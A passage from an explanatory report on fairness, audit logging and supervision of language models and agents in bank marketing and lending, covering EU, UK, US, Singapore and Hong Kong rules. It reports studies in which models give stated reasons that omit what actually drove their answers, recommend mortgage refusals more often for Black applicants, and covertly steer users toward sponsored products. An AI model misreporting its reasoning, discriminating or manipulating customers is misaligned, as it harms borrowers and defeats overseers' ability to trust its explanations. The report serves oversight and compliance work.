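European law makes both kinds of test difficult. The GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the CJEU held in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. These rules therefore restrict guessing customers' ethnicity from their surnames, even if a bank does it only to check that it treats them fairly. The bank can ask customers to volunteer the information, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

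A narrow exception in the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice, and they must delete the data afterwards. The exception covers credit-scoring models but not ordinary marketing models. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it beyond high-risk systems, so a bank should check the adopted text before relying on the exception. British data protection law is more permissive and allows companies, subject to conditions, to use data on ethnicity and health to monitor equality of treatment.

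European law prohibits indirect discrimination by ethnicity in access to services, so a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects. But the law also makes those effects hard for a bank to measure. In the United States, lenders have an established proxy for ethnicity, but Regulation B no longer allows claims based on effects alone. Britain's Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor outcomes for different groups of customers, and British data rules leave room for this.

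### Do explanations expose unfairness?

An explanation of one offer almost never reveals unfair treatment. A woman who asks why she saw a savings account might learn that it ranked above a loan for her. That explanation would be accurate, but a man with the same data would get the same one. She could only discover a gap between the offers women and men receive by comparing her offers with those of thousands of other customers.

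Feature attribution can even be falsely reassuring. If a model does not use ethnicity, attribution will give ethnicity no weight, however large the gap between ethnic groups. The neighbourhood's spending power may be causing the gap, but it looks harmless in a list of inputs.

Explaining the gap itself is more promising. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* tests which inputs are responsible by neutralising them one at a time, giving every applicant the same value for that input without retraining the model. In a gender test on a database of retail borrowers, it finds that neutralising a single input can be enough to make a model pass while preserving its overall accuracy. In the example, suppose the bank gave all customers the same neighbourhood figure and the rates moved from 12% and 8% to 10.5% and 9.5%. The ratio would rise to 0.90, and the neighbourhood would account for three of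 the four percentage points in the gap.

A bank should run this test on the final offers as well as on each model. Imana and colleagues cite Dwork and Ilvento's result that a system made of fair parts can still be unfair. In an offer-selection system, the exclusion rules and margins could create a gap between groups of customers even if each model is fair on its own.

Someone can also use explanations to hide a gap, for instance by merging racial categories, a method that Hwang, Bell and colleagues tested. Others may prefer not to look for one, like the lenders in Chan's experiment whose bonuses depended on repayment. The people who run the fairness test should therefore have no sales target, and should choose the groups and the measure before they see the results.

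## What changes when a language model writes or chooses the message?

Every customer who saw the loan banner in the earlier example read the same text, number 231, "Recommended for you". A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write a different text for each customer, answer their questions afterwards, or pick the product. The American guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI, so much of the practical advice for banks comes from Asia.

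### A model that does not repeat itself

Given the same inputs, the propensity model returns 8% every time until someone refits it. A language model builds its text piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from the likely ones, so two customers with identical records can receive different messages. In a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Retolaza Ardanaz (2026) treats this variation, together with sensitivity to small changes in the prompt (the text the model receives), as the core difficulty in supervising such systems.

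The customer never sees most of that prompt. Bank staff write standing instructions, such as "be friendly, never promise approval, mention our loan where relevant", and software adds documents it has looked up, such as a price list. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave language models real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusal more often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Adding an instruction to decide without bias removed the gap in approvals. Whoever edits the instructions can therefore change who gets a loan without changing the model, so a bank should approve and number its instructions as it does its rule sets.

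The supplier can change the model too, and many contracts do not oblige it to tell the bank, as Fintech News Singapore points out.

### What the record has to hold

Suppose the customer taps the loan banner and asks in the chat whether the loan is cheaper than her overdraft. To reconstruct the answer months later, an auditor needs several fields that the log entry for the banner did not have:

| Field | Entry |
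|---|---|
| Instructions | Version 17, approved on 2 November 2026 |
| Customer's question | "Is this loan cheaper than my overdraft?" |
| Retrieved text | Loan price sheet of 1 October, second paragraph |
| Tool calls | Account lookup; returned an overdraft rate of 11% |
| Model | Supplier's version number and settings |
| First draft | "Yes, at 6% the loan will always save you money." |
| Checks applied | Rate matches price sheet: passed. Forbidden promises: failed on "always" |
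| Text sent | "The loan costs 6% a year and your overdraft costs 11%." |
| Human review | None |

If the bank had raised the loan rate to 6.5% on 10 November, two days before the customer asked, the model would have copied the old rate it received, and the check would have passed because it compared the answer with the same outdated sheet. An auditor without the entry for the retrieved text would probably blame the model. With the entry, the auditor can see that somebody forgot to replace a document, and can find every other customer who got the old rate. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* similarly argues that connecting a model to a firm's own data and systems adds places where things can fail, while much current testing looks at the model alone.

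Discarded drafts are also worth keeping because they show how often the checks rejected what the model wrote. If the bank did not save a draft or the text it sent, rerunning the model is unlikely to recover it.

A bank can keep storage manageable by saving each document version once and logging its number with each answer. An answer takes up a few hundred bytes, but the instructions and documents behind it can run to 20,000. At a million answers a day, saving everything would take 20 gigabytes a day, while logging version numbers would take less than one. Privacy is the harder problem, because people type things into a chat that payment fields don't contain, such as an illness or a coming divorce.

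### Approving a text that does not exist yet

Banks have usually controlled advertisements by approving them before they are sent. A compliance officer checks the rate and the warnings in one letter, and the bank sends it to a million people. If a language model writes a million different letters and the officer spends two minutes on each, the checking takes more than 33,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time for a year.

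Some rules assume that firms send fixed messages written in advance. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, requires a senior employee to approve a message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days (Rule 2210). A message to fewer people counts as correspondence, which the broker must supervise but need not approve individually. If a language model writes a million different texts from one set of instructions, they could arguably fall into either category, and treating them as correspondence would let the largest campaigns avoid advance approval. China's new marketing measures let platforms use only content that the financial institution has approved, a requirement that is hard to meet with freely generated text.

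A generated sentence can also create a legal duty by accident. In the EU, an advertisement for credit that mentions an interest rate must also give standard information, including the annual percentage rate of charge. If the model writes "from 6%", the message breaks the rule unless the software adds that information.

The closest substitute for approving the whole text is approving its parts. If staff write 5 openings, 8 descriptions and 4 closing lines, compliance reads 17 pieces and the model can assemble 160 messages from them. Somebody should still read the combinations, because accurate sentences can mislead when combined. "You have never missed a payment" followed by "You can borrow up to 5,000 euros" sounds like an approval. Reading 160 messages takes a day, but 20 openings, 50 descriptions and 10 closing lines make 10,000 messages, and nobody will read them all. Using approved parts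 gives up much of the appeal of a language model, but the bank then needs to log only the parts' numbers and can reconstruct the message nearly as easily as banner 231.

Automated checks allow a language model to write more freely. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) recommends software that screens an answer before the user sees it and can reject it, generate a new one or add a qualification. Another tool flags passages that do not resemble the source documents. The screening can follow fixed rules or use a second language model, which may miss the same errors as the first.

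Suppose a bank generates 100,000 messages a day and one in a thousand contains a false claim. A checker that catches 90% of the bad messages and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones would stop 90 bad messages a day, let 10 through and raise 1,998 false alarms. The false alarms do little harm, because the software can send a standard text instead.

Under the handbook, employees then review outputs by random sampling or in full, depending on the risk. Random sampling measures common faults well but often misses rare ones. A reviewer who reads 300 of that day's remaining messages has about a 3% chance of seeing any of the ten. She would have to read about 25,000, a quarter of the day's output, to be 95% sure of seeing one. She would do better to concentrate on messages that contain figures, messages to customers in difficulty, and the first messages after a change of model or instructions. The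 handbook also advises banks not to adopt any use of generative AI that they cannot afford to run responsibly.

### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer?

A customer who asks a language model why it suggested a loan gets a fluent reply in plain words, which no propensity model can produce. But the language model generates that reply the same way as any other text, and the reply may leave out the factors that determined the suggestion.

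Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. They then read the model's written reasoning in the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is true.

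In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was, say, larger than another, and then asked again with the two swapped, without planting anything in the prompts. Some models occasionally answered yes both times and argued plausibly for each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini contradicted itself this way on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed to reason at length, did so on 0.04%. A bank can adapt this test by swapping the order in which the model sees two products.

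Other results are more encouraging. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through them, and the model's written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to choose between products, including loans, according to hidden weights on the products' features. When asked afterwards how much each feature counted, the models gave answers that correlated with the true weights at roughly 0.5. Further training raised the correlation to about 0.75.

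Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages may not carry over. The difference between the two kinds of hint probably matters more to a bank. Stated reasons seem most reliable where the model had to work something out, such as the total cost of two loans. They seem least reliable about influences that need no working out, such as a standing instruction to mention the loan.

The reasons a language model gives for its choice may not be the actual ones, so they are a poor basis for a customer explanation. The CJEU asks for the procedure and principles "actually applied", and an American refusal notice must give the actual reasons. If the model did choose the product, the bank can test the model's stated reasons by running the choice again with one thing changed. If it picks the loan 18 times out of 20 with the customer's overdraft in the data and 9 times out of 20 without it,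 the overdraft mattered, whether or not the model mentioned it. A result of 18 against 15 could easily be chance.

Leaving the choice of message to the scoring models and rules is simpler. Software can then take the reasons from the decision log, and the language model only words them. A validator can compare each sentence with the log, and should look hardest for reasons the language model added.

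### Recommendations and persuasion

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested language models as investment advisers in a laboratory study with 64 people. The models often drew out people's preferences as well as human advisers did, but had trouble when someone's wishes conflicted. When they misread the preferences, they could steer people towards unsuitable investments. Participants reported more trust in an extroverted version of the adviser, although it gave worse advice, so choosing between versions by satisfaction survey would have favoured the worse one. A chatbot that names a fund after asking about somebody's savings is much more likely than a banner to be giving regulated advice.

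*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports the test closest to a bank's situation. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book through either a search page or a chat with a language model. The researchers had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search page gave such books better positions, and 61.2% of the time when the model promoted them in conversation. Most did not notice the steering, and a "sponsored" label made no significant difference. Choosing a free book matters less than borrowing, so the effect on loans could be much weaker. Still, a bank that tells its chatbot to favour high-margin products cannot count on a disclosure to undo the effect.

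Evidence on whether personal data make a model more persuasive is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about participants, such as age and education, the odds that they moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to the effect. Extra training for persuasiveness raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A bank that keeps whichever wording sells best is running a crude version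 of that training, so it should measure the accuracy of the winning texts as well as their sales.

### Singapore's toolkit, handbook and work on agents

The handbook with case studies that MAS published in March 2026 is part of an AI risk management toolkit that a consortium of firms wrote in a project called MindForge. The toolkit covers generative AI and agents as well as older models, and the consortium will update it to reflect what MAS expects, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). A companion volume for executives lists 17 considerations, according to Linklaters, including building in guardrails, testing before release and recording every later change so that it can be traced and reviewed.

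The toolkit is most concrete about suppliers. It includes a form called the AI Card, on which a supplier describes its model, the intended use, known limits, monitoring and training data. According to Fintech News Singapore, suppliers tend to decline questions about training data. When they do, the bank can test the product itself, ask an outside auditor to vouch for it, or accept a promise of compensation, which doesn't prevent harm. This advice is sensible, though some of it comes from suppliers, since Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses belonged to the consortium.

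The banking association's handbook is dated May 2025 on its cover but came out four days after the toolkit. Ten banks contributed, and it draws on more than thirty uses of generative AI. Its nine guardrails include the output checks and sampling described above, a central library of tested prompts, and disclosure to users in proportion to the risk. Its two worked cases are summarising documents and writing code, so a marketing team has to adapt the advice itself. The handbook also treats the model's explainability as beyond a bank's present control, which is realistic for a bank that rents its model. The bank must still explain its decisions, which is another reason not to let the language model make them.

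An agent can act as well as write, for example by sending the loan message itself. On 3 July 2026 MAS and a group of firms published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which checks what an agent proposes before it happens. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its parts. Suppose an agent proposes to offer the customer a loan of 5,000 euros. The system first confirms which registered agent made the proposal. It then checks the proposal against the bank's rules, for instance that she has not opted out of marketing and is not behind on her payments. Depending on the result, it blocks the message, refers it to a member of staff, allows it, or allows it and flags it for monitoring. A log that nobody can edit undetected records the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome.

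The proposal also states why the agent intends to act. Given the results of the hint experiments, an auditor should trust that stated reason less than the rules applied and the evidence attached. In one of the framework's case studies, agents draft client materials within approved content boundaries for staff to use, which resembles the kit of approved parts. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) names OCBC, Visa and Mastercard among the firms in the case studies.

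Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. The law firm Charltons Quantum still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as joint work with industry and later became more binding. This advice seems reasonable, since the toolkit follows the structure of guidelines that MAS has now adopted. The next step could come with the 2027 consultation on agents that Tan reported.

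### Hong Kong's circular

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, addressed customer protection earlier and more directly. Its circular of 19 August 2024, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends principles from 2019 on big data and AI to generative AI that customers encounter, including in chatbots and in targeted sales and marketing. The principles cover governance, fairness, transparency and data protection, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued HKMA Circular on consumer protection on the use of generative AI*.

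The circular is not binding, but it goes further than Singapore's handbook. Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that, under the circular, customers should be able to opt out of generative AI and boards remain accountable for every decision it drives. A human should also keep control of decisions in the early stage of use. Opting out of a chatbot means reaching a person. For a generated loan message, the bank needs a standard text to send instead, which it should have anyway in case the checker fails.

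HKMA has since concentrated on trials. Its sandbox, a controlled setting where banks test generative AI, admitted its first group in early 2025. The resulting report, announced in HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), gives guidance on preparing data, adjusting models and evaluating their output. In March 2026 the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions joined the sandbox through the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026). A bank whose chatbot might move from discussing savings accounts to discussing funds could therefore test it with both HKMA and the securities regulator.

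### Article 50 of the AI Act

The European Union's rule is narrower and binding. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The law that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 did not delay this requirement.

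Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must also mark the output so that software can detect its origin, but the customer does not see this marking. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Text needs a visible label only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a private loan offer does not need one.

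A customer who chats with the bank's assistant therefore learns that it is a machine, but the bank need not tell a customer that the same model wrote her loan message. The Consumer Credit Directive requires the message to disclose that the offer is based on automated processing, but not that a model wrote the text. She may lose little by this, since she never knew which copywriter wrote banner 231 either. But a person at the bank read that banner before it went out, and she may reasonably assume that someone also read her message.
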